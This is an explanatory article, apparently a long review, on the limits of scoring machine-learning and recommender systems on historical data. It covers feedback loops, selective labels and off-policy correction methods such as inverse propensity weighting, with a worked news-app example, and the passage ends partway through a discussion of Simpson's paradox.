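# Blind spots of offline machine-learning evaluation: historical data as ground truth and the assumption that adaptation is desirable

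## How AI systems are scored on recorded data, and the three assumptions involved

Offline evaluation means scoring a machine-learning system on data recorded earlier, without letting the system act on anyone. For example, engineers score a film recommender on the ratings people gave last year, or a hospital's risk model on the records of patients discharged long ago. Offline evaluation is most common in research on recommender systems, the software that chooses which articles, films or products a person sees. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70% of published studies relied on offline evaluation.

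Researchers developed offline evaluation on tasks like reading handwriting, where the right answer stays the same regardless of the system's output. Many systems now affect what people do. A recommender changes what they read, and a risk model changes which patients a doctor calls back. A score on old records is a good guide to such systems only if certain assumptions about the people involved are true, and researchers mostly leave those assumptions unstated.

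### Hold-out tests and benchmarks

The basic procedure is the hold-out test. To build a model that reads handwritten digits, researchers collect images and have people label each one with the digit it shows. They set some of the images aside and train the model on the rest, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They then run the model on the images they set aside and count how often it agrees with the labels. They test on separate images because a model that had memorised its training images would score perfectly on those but could still fail on a new one.

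Ground truth is the set of recorded answers that a test treats as correct. In digit recognition, it is the label a person gave each digit. For a recommender, it is usually something a user did. For example, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the part of users' past interactions hidden from the model as the ground truth for judging its recommendations.

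The score itself is an average. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* a hidden example, *y* its recorded answer and *n* the number of hidden examples. The penalty for a mismatch is ℓ, which for digits can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Researchers want to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over an endless supply of fresh examples. The score is a fair estimate of this error if the hidden examples played no part in building the model, are independent draws from the same source as the fresh ones, and are numerous enough. The same-source condition can fail when people are involved, because using a model may change the source.

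A benchmark is a fixed, shared test set and scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka list its parts as a prediction target, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. MNIST, the best-known digit benchmark, has all of these, and researchers regard it as solved because current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it. Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed his dataset to other researchers. Benchmarking became standard after the American defence research agency DARPA, tired of large promises, adopted shared tasks with hidden test data in the late 1980s. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarises the method as splitting the data, allowing any use of the training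 part, ranking the models on the test part and letting their builders compete.

Researchers test recommender systems the same way, using logs of behaviour. *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which the tester removes one action, such as a purchase, from a person's history, and the algorithm makes recommendations from what is left. If the removed item is among them, the algorithm scores a hit. The tester repeats this for many people and items.

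Testers must choose which recorded actions to hide from the model. In *Evaluating Recommendation Systems*, Shani and Gunawardana say they should ideally replay the whole log in time order, with the model predicting each choice before it is revealed. That takes a lot of computing, so testers often hide actions at random. Mancino and colleagues warn that a random split can put later actions in the training data and earlier ones in the test, so the model learns from actions that came after the ones it has to predict.

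### Field trials

A field trial compares systems while real people use them. Ideally, evaluators assign the versions at random, so that later differences between the groups come from the versions and not from the people. Online companies call this an A/B test. A user study falls between a field trial and evaluation on recorded data. Recruited participants try a system under controlled conditions and often answer questions about it.

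According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), live experiments can need millions of users to detect a small effect, take weeks, and give some users a worse service in the meantime. Companies therefore test candidates offline first and run live experiments on only the few that pass. Shani and Gunawardana likewise give offline experiments the modest role of filtering out unsuitable approaches.

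Most academic researchers have no live platform, though, so their evaluation tends to stop at the first stage, offline testing. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveyed research on recommenders that match the mix of a person's past interests. Of the studies it covered, 88% tested offline, 8% ran user studies, and only one reported a live experiment.

An offline test measures how well a system predicts what people did under an earlier arrangement, while a field trial measures what they do when the new system is running. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, Yan recalls that when he first worked on recommenders, he found it odd to score them on a static log, because recommendations change what customers see and therefore what they can click on.

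### An invented news app

An invented news app shows how far the two answers can diverge. On each visit the app puts one article at the top of the page, about either sport or science, and records whether the reader clicks it. It picks the topic by lot, with sport nine times as likely as science. Researchers call an earlier rule of this kind, whose choices produced the data, the logging policy. After 1,000 visits the records look like this:

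| Topic shown | Visits | Clicks | Click rate when shown | Share of all clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 900 | 90 | 10% | 82% |
| Science | 100 | 20 | 20% | 18% |

A team now wants a model that predicts which topic a reader will click, and scores its candidates on the 110 recorded clicks. A model that always predicts sport matches 90 of them, or 82%, and one that always predicts science matches the other 20, or 18%. The sport model scores much higher, although readers clicked science twice as often as sport when each was shown. If those rates held, 1,000 visits with sport at the top would bring 100 clicks, and 1,000 visits with science at the top would bring 200.

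It matters that the old rule chose at random. If it had shown science only to readers known to like it, the 20% figure would be a poor estimate for other readers.

### The three assumptions

To install the winner of that leaderboard on the strength of its score, the team has to assume three things:

1. The records are ground truth. What people did in the recorded data is the right answer to the question the system faces.
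2. Adaptation to a correct prediction is desirable. Adaptation means a change in what a system does for a person or group because of what it predicts about them; the assumption is that if the prediction is right, the change is good.
3. The adaptation leaves people's behaviour unaffected. They go on acting after deployment, when the system's outputs reach them, as they acted in the records.

This list is an interpretation of common practice, and no author seems to set out all three assumptions together. Mancino and colleagues come closest. They write that offline evaluation assumes that past interactions are a meaningful proxy for preferences and that success at predicting hidden interactions goes with good recommendations. They add that the method neglects how recommendations influence what users do later.

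Treating the news app's records as ground truth means taking 110 clicks as the full account of what readers wanted. But in 900 visits the reader never saw a science article. If those readers resembled the other 100, about 180 of them would have clicked one, and the test gives no credit for these missing clicks. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that their field still treats behaviour as truth in this way.

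How bad the problem is depends on where the records came from. The media site Upworthy ran tests that kept the article and image fixed and chose the headline at random. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that a difference in clicks therefore reflects the wording alone. In ordinary recommender logs, an item's click rate reflects its appeal, its place in the list, and the earlier system's guess about who would like it. In MIND, for example, a public dataset of news reading, a recommender chose all the lists.

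Statistical correction and richer data can each fix some of this. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compares results from sparse logs with results from dense feedback, which is harder to collect. For the news app, dense feedback would mean asking every reader about both topics. The paper also acknowledges that the results of even a perfect offline evaluation may not hold in live use. The other two assumptions are a large part of the reason.

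Suppose a model correctly predicts that a reader will click football transfer rumours every morning, and the app adapts by filling her page with them. Whether this helps her depends on why she opened the app, which the click log doesn't record. She might also have found the rumours anyway, in which case the recommendation added nothing. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) reports a move away from pure accuracy measures because an accurate recommendation need not be useful. Said and colleagues object more sharply that researchers score models on finding what users already found, and hardly ever on whether users end up with something better.

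The assumption about unaffected behaviour is that the 20% rate would hold if science were at the top every day. That rate comes from 100 visits made when science was rare. Readers who saw it at the top every day might tire of it, and if the rate fell to 8%, science would bring fewer clicks than sport. They might also come to like it more. The records can't show which would happen, however they are rearranged, because they include no visits made under similar conditions.

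Shani and Gunawardana acknowledge, more openly than most, that an offline experimenter must assume that behaviour before deployment is a good model of behaviour after it, and so cannot directly measure the recommender's influence on its users. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) finds that much of the field assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that preferences stay fixed and that recommendations do not alter them. Preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the app, as when interest in sport falls at the end of the season. Newer data will account for that kind of change, but if it comes from the old app, it will not show how readers respond to the new one.

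### Feedback loops

Once the team installs the winning model, the log starts to record how readers respond to that model's choices. If the app now shows sport in 990 of every 1,000 visits and science in the other 10, then at the old click rates the next 1,000 visits yield 99 clicks on sport and 2 on science. Scored on these new records, the always-sport model matches 99 of the 101 clicks. Its score has risen from 82% to 98%, although readers' tastes have not changed. A team that trusts the score will show even less science next time.

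This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change behaviour or records, which then shape its later outputs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several kinds. The news app has a model feedback loop, because the data used to train or check the model depend on decisions that followed from its earlier predictions. If repeatedly showing readers sport also made them like it more, the app would have an individual feedback loop too, in which the decision changes the person.

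De Myttenaere's group measured an effect similar to the app's rising score at Viadeo, a professional network that recommended skills for members to add to their profiles. The group tested two simple algorithms, each of which suggested its own fixed set of five skills to everyone. One suggested the skills that Viadeo had promoted most in its recent campaigns, and the other suggested common skills that Viadeo had not promoted. Neither algorithm changed over the period, but the first one's offline score rose by more than 25% and the second one's fell by 33%, because members had been accepting Viadeo's suggestions and those acceptances were now part of the test data. Some members presumably did have the skills they added, but the new records still favored the skills Viadeo had promoted, so they were a biased basis for choosing its next algorithm.

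### Where the assumptions do no harm

These problems do not arise when an astronomer trains a model to sort photographs of galaxies into spirals and ellipticals. The light in the photographs left the galaxies long before anyone built the model, and the galaxies do not respond to its labels. They behave the same after deployment as before, and there is no adaptation to judge as desirable or undesirable. The labels used to score the model can still be wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the images in ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, have several plausible labels, though the benchmark accepts only one. Someone can correct a bad label by looking at the picture again, but rechecking the news app's log cannot show whether a reader would have clicked on an article they never saw.

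A weather forecast does not change the wind, yet Freiesleben and Zezulka show that even here a good score does not guarantee a good decision. GraphCast, a machine-learning forecaster, beat the leading operational system on several key measures of the benchmark WeatherBench. But at longer ranges it tends to produce blurry forecasts, because a smooth guess hedges against error, and the standard metrics often penalise errors on storms too lightly. Those errors may be the ones that matter to an energy company planning its backup supply.

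Recommendation differs most from the galaxy example. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, contrast it with recognising shapes in an image or diagnosing a condition from medical tests, because a recommender both learns from and predicts human behaviour, and often aims to change it. The contrast holds for diagnosis only until a doctor acts on it, because treatment changes the outcome that the hospital then records.

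Researchers hold five broad views on how far to trust or repair the three assumptions: that historical data are a sound basis for testing, that statistics can correct biased records, that predictions change what they predict, that acting on an accurate prediction can be wrong, and that systems need testing in use with real or simulated people. They disagree about the evidence on whether rankings from historical data hold after deployment, whether adapting to predictions improves results for people, and how much people change their behaviour in response.

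## The case for testing on historical data

Defenders of offline evaluation mostly accept that it predicts a system's performance in use imperfectly. They value it because researchers can check one another's work cheaply and without exposing anyone to an untried system. They can also point to conditions under which the prediction error is provably small.

### Shared data, low cost and no exposure

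Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits the speed of progress in machine learning more to a way of working he calls frictionless reproducibility than to any single invention. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a common task with a public leaderboard. Someone who hears of a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change one part and publish the outcome. Others then build on the changes that helped.

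Donoho argues that the process stalls if any of these elements is missing. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, had shared data and a common score, but few teams shared their code, so others could not build on it. In much clinical research, patient records are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) point out that outsiders can't inspect the set-up of a live A/B test on a company's platform or verify its result, because the company owns the recommender.

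Code sharing is far from universal, even where it is possible. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication effort in psychology and cognitive science in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced. Sharing has increased a good deal in recommender research. In *Green Recommender Systems*, Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that one of the 32 full papers at RecSys, the field's main conference, shared code in 2013, compared with 29 of 47 in 2023, though three of the linked repositories were empty or unreachable.

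Offline tests are also much faster than live ones. On the Rees46 shopping dataset, Hidasi and Czapp ranked all 172,756 products 887,369 times in 205 seconds on one graphics processor.

The argument about exposure is strongest in medicine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the health-records company Epic. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital can run this kind of check on past patients' records before nurses receive any alerts.

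### How many studies rely on offline tests alone

Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, looked at 117 recommender papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, in 2018 and 2019. More than 92% used only offline experiments. At RecSys, which explicitly invites research on users, almost three in four papers did.

Even specialists in evaluation mostly work offline. *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Bauer, Zangerle and Said, 2024) reviewed 57 papers from 2017 to 2022 on how to evaluate recommenders. Offline experiments appeared in 38 of them, user studies in 12 and online experiments in 6, and every paper with an online experiment also used another method. Only two of the research-paper recommenders covered by *Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025) had an online evaluation.

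These figures show how convenient the method is, but not whether it works. Jannach and Bauer grant that it is repeatable and not tied to one application, but they think the field relies on it because accuracy is easy to measure. They cite several studies in which offline results predicted live results poorly. Habit also plays a part. Bauer, Said and Zangerle (2024) report that authors often justify their choice of datasets, metrics or comparison systems only by noting that earlier papers made the same choice.

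### Evaluating a learning method and evaluating an application

Whether an offline score is good enough depends on what someone wants to learn from it. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two purposes. A learner-centric evaluation assesses a learning method, for example whether a new algorithm performs better than an old one when both are trained on the same data. An application-centric evaluation assesses what will happen when a particular model is used in a particular setting, with its staff, customers and other software.

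Offline testing is a natural choice for the first purpose. If two algorithms are trained on the same images and tested on the same hidden images, the comparison is fair, and it does not depend on how anyone would react to their outputs. A researcher who claims only that one algorithm generalises better to similar data need not assume that people will behave the same after deployment.

Hutchinson and colleagues found that research papers mostly follow this pattern. They sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging, of which 195 evaluated a machine-learning model. Of these, 175 used test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Only 53 used test data from a different distribution, and some used both. Few papers reported how uncertain their scores were. Just 31 gave a test of statistical significance, and 26 gave error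 bars of any sort.

Problems arise when a developer uses a score produced for another purpose to judge whether a system is fit for use. Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that a developer would need to make to treat accuracy on test data as a measure of fitness for use, and two of them concern feedback.

"Abstractability from context" reduces the model's surroundings to the inputs it receives and the answers on record. Suppose a school uses a model to predict which pupils will drop out, and teachers give extra help to the pupils it flags. The evaluation includes each pupil's data and whether that pupil dropped out, but not the teachers or the extra help. Its setup therefore excludes feedback loops and the people who act on the model's outputs.

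The other is test data validity, the assumption that accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use:

$$P(\hat{y}=y)\approx P(\hat{y}'=y')$$

If the extra help works, some flagged pupils will stay in school. The probability that a prediction ŷ matches the true outcome y will then differ between the test data and the model in use, because using the model has changed the outcomes it predicts.

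Testing on newer data, or on data from another school, relaxes the assumption of test data validity, but the evaluation still leaves out the teachers. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that evaluators cannot always avoid such assumptions, and ask them to state and examine the ones they make.

In practice this often does not happen. Liu and colleagues write that most of the decision systems now used in courts, hospitals, schools and social services come from models benchmarked for accuracy, with no mechanism to hold anyone accountable for whether outcomes improve. Many public bodies lack the data or staff to build their own systems, so they buy from vendors whose reported scores come from other populations. Defenders of offline testing can fairly call this a misuse of the scores, but it is very common, and leaderboards include no warning against it.

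### Careless tests

Some of the method's failures come from poor execution. Hidasi and Czapp, of the recommendation company Gravity R&D, describe four errors they found throughout a decade of papers, and blame authors who copied earlier set-ups without checking them.

One mistake in offline testing is to use a dataset that does not suit the task. Researchers often use ratings to test models that learn from the order of people's choices, although people may rate a film long after watching it. Hidasi and Czapp removed the part of a recommender that tracks order and measured how often the next item still appeared among its top five suggestions. This hit rate fell by 15% on browsing sessions from an online shop. It fell by less than 1% on ratings of Amazon beauty products, so those data contain almost no order to learn. It fell by 26% on the film-rating dataset MovieLens, but because of how the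 file is sorted. Many ratings there have the same timestamp, and the file lists tied ratings by item number, which creates sequences that no viewer followed.

Trimming the data heavily is another error, because it can change which model performs best. With the full training data, a neural recommender did 5.7% better than a simpler method that looks for similar browsing sessions. When both were trained on only the last 14 days of data, the neural model did 29.6% worse than the simpler method.

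Tests can also leak information from the future, as they do when data is split at random. In *On Challenges of Evaluating Recommender Systems in Offline Setting*, Sun examined 88 RecSys papers from 2020 to 2022 and found that 34% split their data at random. Another 25% held out each user's last action, which allows the same leak because different users' last actions fall on different dates. Sun then added up to five years of future data to the training sets of four recommenders. All four began to recommend items that did not yet exist at the time of the test, and the recommenders' ranking changed in no consistent way.

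The last error is to rank the right item against a small random sample, when a real recommender must rank the whole catalogue. If a model places the right item 1,490th out of 10,000, only about 15 of 100 randomly chosen items will rank above it. The item then has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20, and the model gets credit for a recommendation that no user would have seen. When Hidasi and Czapp sampled 100 items on one shopping dataset, a model that led by 8.1% under full ranking trailed by 4.7%.

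Researchers can fix each of these errors without live users by choosing suitable data, trimming less of it, splitting it by date and ranking every item. On this view, they should repair offline testing and keep using it, especially since most have no alternative. Hidasi and Czapp call offline evaluation fundamentally imperfect and say that the ability to predict behaviour correlates only loosely with live performance. They do not claim that these fixes would make it accurate.

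Said and colleagues replied in 2025 that the repairs are not happening. Their title echoes a 2011 blog post in which Xavier Amatriain complained that the field was "doing it all wrong", for example by treating the difference between one and two stars as equal to the difference between four and five. Fifteen years later, they write, researchers have changed their metrics but still optimise on historical data, and random splits remain common even in studies of evaluation. They also question how useful reproducibility is. Three popular software packages, Elliot, RecBole and Cornac, can give significantly different results for the same algorithm with matching settings, and most papers report a single run, so another team can rerun such an experiment perfectly and learn very little from it.

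The persistence of old errors reflects poorly on researchers' habits, but it is weak evidence against testing on historical data, since a badly run test cannot show what a well-run one would achieve. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* comes closer to showing that. Some of the designs it used on MovieLens split the data by date and ranked the full catalogue, which avoids two of the four errors. The study compared how its designs ranked 97 model configurations with rankings from a much denser set of judgements, in which 51 users said how much they wanted to watch each of many films.

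Agreement was weak. The study measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For lists of ten films that users were very interested in watching, the best design reached 0.29, so the two rankings put a little under two thirds of all pairs of models in the same order. For lists of 100, the best figure was 0.43, from a different design. The model that ranked first on the dense judgements ranked only 40th under that design. The study covered only 51 people, who may not watch every film they say they want to watch. Still, careful design left a large gap between the two rankings, even without considering how users would react to a new system.

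### When feedback is small

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, takes up that question and works out when users' reactions can be ignored. The setting is financial markets, where people trade on forecasts and their trades move the prices that the forecasts were about. Schmitt separates a model's historical risk, its average loss when nobody acts on its forecasts, from its deployment risk, its average loss when somebody does. The difference between them is the feedback gap, Γ. A short proof limits its size:

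$$|\Gamma(f)|\le L\;\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(H)\,\lVert\pi_f(H)\rVert\big]$$

Here *H* is the history available to model *f* when it makes a forecast, π is the action that follows, such as a trade, and the bars denote the action's size. The responsiveness κ is the most the distribution of outcomes can shift per unit of action. The sensitivity *L* is the most the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit, and it equals 1 for absolute error. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over histories.

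After a given history, an action can shift the outcomes by an average distance of at most κ times the action's size. Shifting an outcome changes the loss by at most *L* times the distance shifted. Multiplying these two limits and averaging over all histories proves the bound.

Suppose two models have offline losses of 0.20 and 0.23, the sensitivity is 1, the responsiveness is 0.5 everywhere, and each model's average action is 0.02. Each feedback gap is then at most 1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. In use, the first model's loss is at most 0.21 and the second's is at least 0.22, so the first model still has the lower loss. If the average action were 0.04, each gap could be as large as 0.02, the two ranges would overlap, and the first model would no longer be guaranteed to have the lower loss.

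This gives defenders a precise version of the intuition that a weather forecast is safer to test on historical records than a news recommender. It also shows that a model's complexity doesn't determine whether such a test is safe. Schmitt notes that an elaborate model with little effect on the market may be safe to judge on past data, while a simple one that controls a lot of money may not be.

The formula averages the product of responsiveness and action size, so multiplying their separate averages can give the wrong bound. Suppose that responsiveness is 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest, and that the model acts only in the responsive half, with actions of size 0.04. Average responsiveness is still 0.5 and the average action is still 0.02, but the bound doubles to 0.02, and a lead of 0.03 is no longer safe. This would happen with a recommender that pushes hardest on the most impressionable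 users.

The result also assumes that the histories come from before deployment and that the system acts only once, so the bound does not limit the effects of repeated actions. The bound covers only prediction error, and a model whose forecasts stay accurate may still lead to actions that help nobody.

### Who could know the responsiveness in advance?

To use the bound, a tester needs a value for κ, and Schmitt proves that records made without the system's actions cannot supply one. In the simplest case, the next outcome is

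$$Y=\mu(H)+\beta A+\varepsilon$$

where μ is the part that history predicts, *A* is the action, β is its effect and ε is noise. In the records nobody acted on the forecasts, so *A* is zero and the term βA vanishes. Every value of β fits the data equally well, yet each implies a different deployment risk. More data of the same kind would not help.

Schmitt compares a forecaster that predicts the full signal in the data with one that predicts a quarter of it. On historical data, the full forecaster has the lower squared error, 0.25 against about 0.81. But in this example, trading on a forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, and the full forecaster trades more. The partial forecaster becomes more accurate when the strength of that push, multiplied by the share of the market that follows the forecast, exceeds 0.6. The historical records are identical above and below that threshold,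 so they can't show which forecaster would be more accurate in use.

Knowledge from outside the records is sometimes enough to estimate κ. An astronomer can set κ to zero for galaxies on physical grounds, and a small investor may know from experience that trades of a certain size barely move the price. Someone with only a public dataset of clicks has no comparable basis for an estimate. A company that has run similar systems is in a better position to estimate κ, provided its earlier actions varied for reasons unrelated to the outcomes.

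Schmitt shows that if a tester randomises the actions and their effect is roughly linear, an ordinary regression can estimate the short-term response, with an error that shrinks as observations accumulate. Schmitt still considers historical benchmarks essential for catching overfitting, leaked data and unrealistic cost assumptions. But to show that feedback is too small to change the benchmark's ranking, someone must usually have let a system act on people, at least on a small scale and partly at random. Some existing logs, like the invented news app's, already contain such choices.

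## The view that biased records can be corrected

The news app chose its topics at random, with known probabilities. Statisticians can use those probabilities to correct its log and estimate how many clicks a different rule would have brought, without showing anyone a new page. Researchers call this off-policy or counterfactual evaluation. Its supporters agree that a raw score on old records can mislead, but they think a tester can remove the bias if someone recorded how the earlier system made its choices.

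### Three ways that earlier decisions shape the records

Readers of the news app could click only on what it showed them. Researchers call this exposure bias, and it favours models that make the same choices as the app did.

Courts and banks have a similar gap in their records, which researchers call selective labels. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them, and a bank finds out whether someone would repay a loan only if it lends to them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the recorded outcome as

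$$Y=D\times Y^{*}$$

Here *Y\** is 1 if the person would default on the loan, or would commit misconduct if released, and 0 otherwise. *D* is 1 if they got the loan or were released. For a detained defendant, *D* is 0, so the recorded outcome is 0 whatever that person would have done. A tester who treated those zeros as true outcomes would count every detained defendant as safe to release.

D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data in such cases come from the decision system that the new one is supposed to improve. Better data are hard to collect because few people would let an unproven system decide who goes free.

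Complete records can also measure the wrong thing. A proxy label is a convenient measure that stands in for the real target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a widely used program that picks out patients with complex health needs for extra help. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for those needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on treating them, and at any given risk score they were considerably sicker than White patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

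The statistical corrections described below deal with exposure bias and some cases of selective labels. They do not fix proxy labels. When costs are the proxy, even a perfectly corrected estimate is still an estimate of costs, so someone has to choose a better label.

### How a system in production raises its own score

De Myttenaere and colleagues also explain why, at Viadeo, the offline score of an unchanging algorithm rose after the network had promoted the skills it suggests. For an algorithm that suggests the same five skills to everyone, the score at time *t* is

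$$L_t=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{suggested skills}}P_t(i)$$

where *P* is the probability that the skill the tester hides from a member's profile is skill *i*. Viadeo ran recommendation campaigns 330 and 430 days after it launched the feature. After each one, the recommended skills quickly became more common in profiles, so their probabilities rose and those of other skills fell. The algorithm's five suggestions stayed the same, but the test now asked for them more often.

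*Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by the same group, warns that this feedback loop can lead to a "winner take all" outcome, in which the algorithm in production will probably keep winning offline tests even if it would rank lower in a fair test.

The group's remedy is to weight each skill so that the probabilities in the new data match those from before the campaigns. Testing only on the old data would also avoid the bias, but it would discard new members and real changes in people's profiles. The 2014 paper assumed that a correction that worked for fixed lists of suggestions would also help with other algorithms. The later paper tested this and found it partly true. Adjusting 20 skills was enough to steady the score of the algorithm whose suggestions agreed with Viadeo's campaigns. For two algorithms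 that base their suggestions on other members' profiles, the weights reduced the bias but the scores still moved, because the campaigns had changed which skills appear together in a profile and weights on single skills cannot reverse that.

### Inverse propensity weighting

A more exact correction uses the probability of each choice under the logging policy, which statisticians call its propensity. Inverse propensity weighting gives each recorded outcome a weight of one over that probability.

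Suppose the logging policy shows topic *a* with probability *p*, and readers who see it click at an average rate μ. To value the policy "always show *a*", the tester gives every click on *a* a weight of 1/*p* and counts every other visit as zero. On average a visit then contributes

$$p\times\frac{\mu}{p}=\mu$$

which is what the visit would have brought if the app had always shown *a*. The probability cancels, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many logs. The same reasoning covers a candidate policy π that picks a topic for each reader *x*:

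$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1\{\pi(x_i)=a_i\}}{p(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here *a* is the topic the log shows for visit *i*, *r* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the indicator **1** equals 1 only where the candidate would have made the same choice as the log. For the news app's 1,000 visits this gives:

| Policy | Matching visits | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks | Estimated clicks per visit | Standard error |
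|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sport | 900 | 90 | 1.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Always science | 100 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.044 |

The correction reverses the order of the raw offline scores, in which sport led by 82% to 18%.

The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is larger for science because each science click counts ten times. A weighted click is worth 1/*p* and occurs with probability *p*μ, so its average square is μ/*p*, and the standard error is

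$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu/p-\mu^{2}}{n}}$$

The difference between the two policies is 0.10 clicks a visit, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. Science is probably better, but how much better is very uncertain. If the app had shown science in only 1% of visits, the estimate would have been based on about ten visits, with a standard error of about 0.14.

### Replaying a random log

Some recommenders learn as they go, so each choice depends on the clicks they have received so far. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, describe a way to test them on a log in which every one of *K* articles had the same chance of appearing. The tester goes through the log visit by visit and asks the algorithm which article it would show. If its choice matches the log, the tester keeps the visit, counts any click and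 lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise the tester drops the visit and the algorithm learns nothing. The estimate is the average over the *T* visits kept:

$$\hat V_{\text{replay}}=\frac1T\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{kept visits}}r_t$$

Because the logged choice was random, each visit has a 1/*K* chance of being kept, whoever the reader is. Li and colleagues prove that the sequence of kept visits has the same probability as it would if the algorithm ran live, provided that visits are independent draws from one unchanging population.

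A test of the replay method used about 40 million visits to Yahoo's front page from ten days in November 2009, with about 20 articles available at any moment. One policy was also running live on other visitors at the time, and the replay estimate of its click rate was very close to the live rate on every day. A second test compared three learning algorithms over two periods of 16 and 18 days. Unrecorded business rules made the live click rates differ from the replayed ones, but by a similar factor for each algorithm on a given day, so the replayed rates could still be used to compare the algorithms.

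With 20 articles to choose from, replay discards 19 of every 20 logged visits. It also needs a period of purely random recommendations, which serve the people who get them less well. The method can work with recommendations chosen with unequal probabilities, but then it discards even more visits.

### Combining weights with a model

Another approach is to train a model that predicts the click rate for any reader and topic, and average its predictions for the topics the new policy would choose. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this the direct method. Its estimates have little random error, but they are wrong if the model is wrong, and more data of the same kind will not correct them. The model is also likely to be least accurate for topics the old system seldom chose.

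The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q\big(x_i,\pi(x_i)\big)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{\pi(x_i)=a_i\}}{\hat p(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

Here *q̂* is the predicted click rate and *p̂* the estimated probability of the logged choice. Suppose a model of the news app predicts that every reader clicks science 15% of the time. That would give 15 clicks in the 100 visits that showed science, but the log has 20. The five extra clicks, each with a weight of ten, add 50 clicks per 1,000 visits, or 0.05 a visit. The estimate becomes 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which is correct even though the model is wrong, and the standard error falls from 0.044 to 0.040.

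A doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. Dudík and colleagues also prove that if the model is off by Δ and the probabilities by a fraction δ, the bias is the average of the product Δδ. With a model that is off by 0.05 and probabilities off by 10%, the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.005 on average. For science in the news app, the same errors would put the direct method off by 0.05 and plain weighting off by 0.02.

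Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine classification datasets, revealing only one randomly chosen part of each answer. The direct method misjudged a classifier's error rate by 6 to 28 percentage points, while the other two methods had almost no bias. In a second test, they estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from uneven samples of its users. The doubly robust estimate's typical error averaged 13.6% smaller than that of inverse propensity weighting.

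### Conditions for the corrections to work

These guarantees depend on three conditions. The tester must know the probability of each logged choice, or estimate it well. The logging policy must have had some chance of choosing every option the new policy would choose. And nothing missing from the records can have influenced both the choice and the outcome. Most real records fail at least one of these conditions, but the news app meets all three because it chose randomly between two topics with fixed odds.

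Few public datasets include the probabilities. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, examined what happens when researchers ignore or guess them. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison reverses when separate groups are combined. In a study of kidney stones, one treatment did better than another on small stones (93% success against 87%) and on large ones (73% against 69%), but worse overall (78% against 83%), because doctors had used it mainly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

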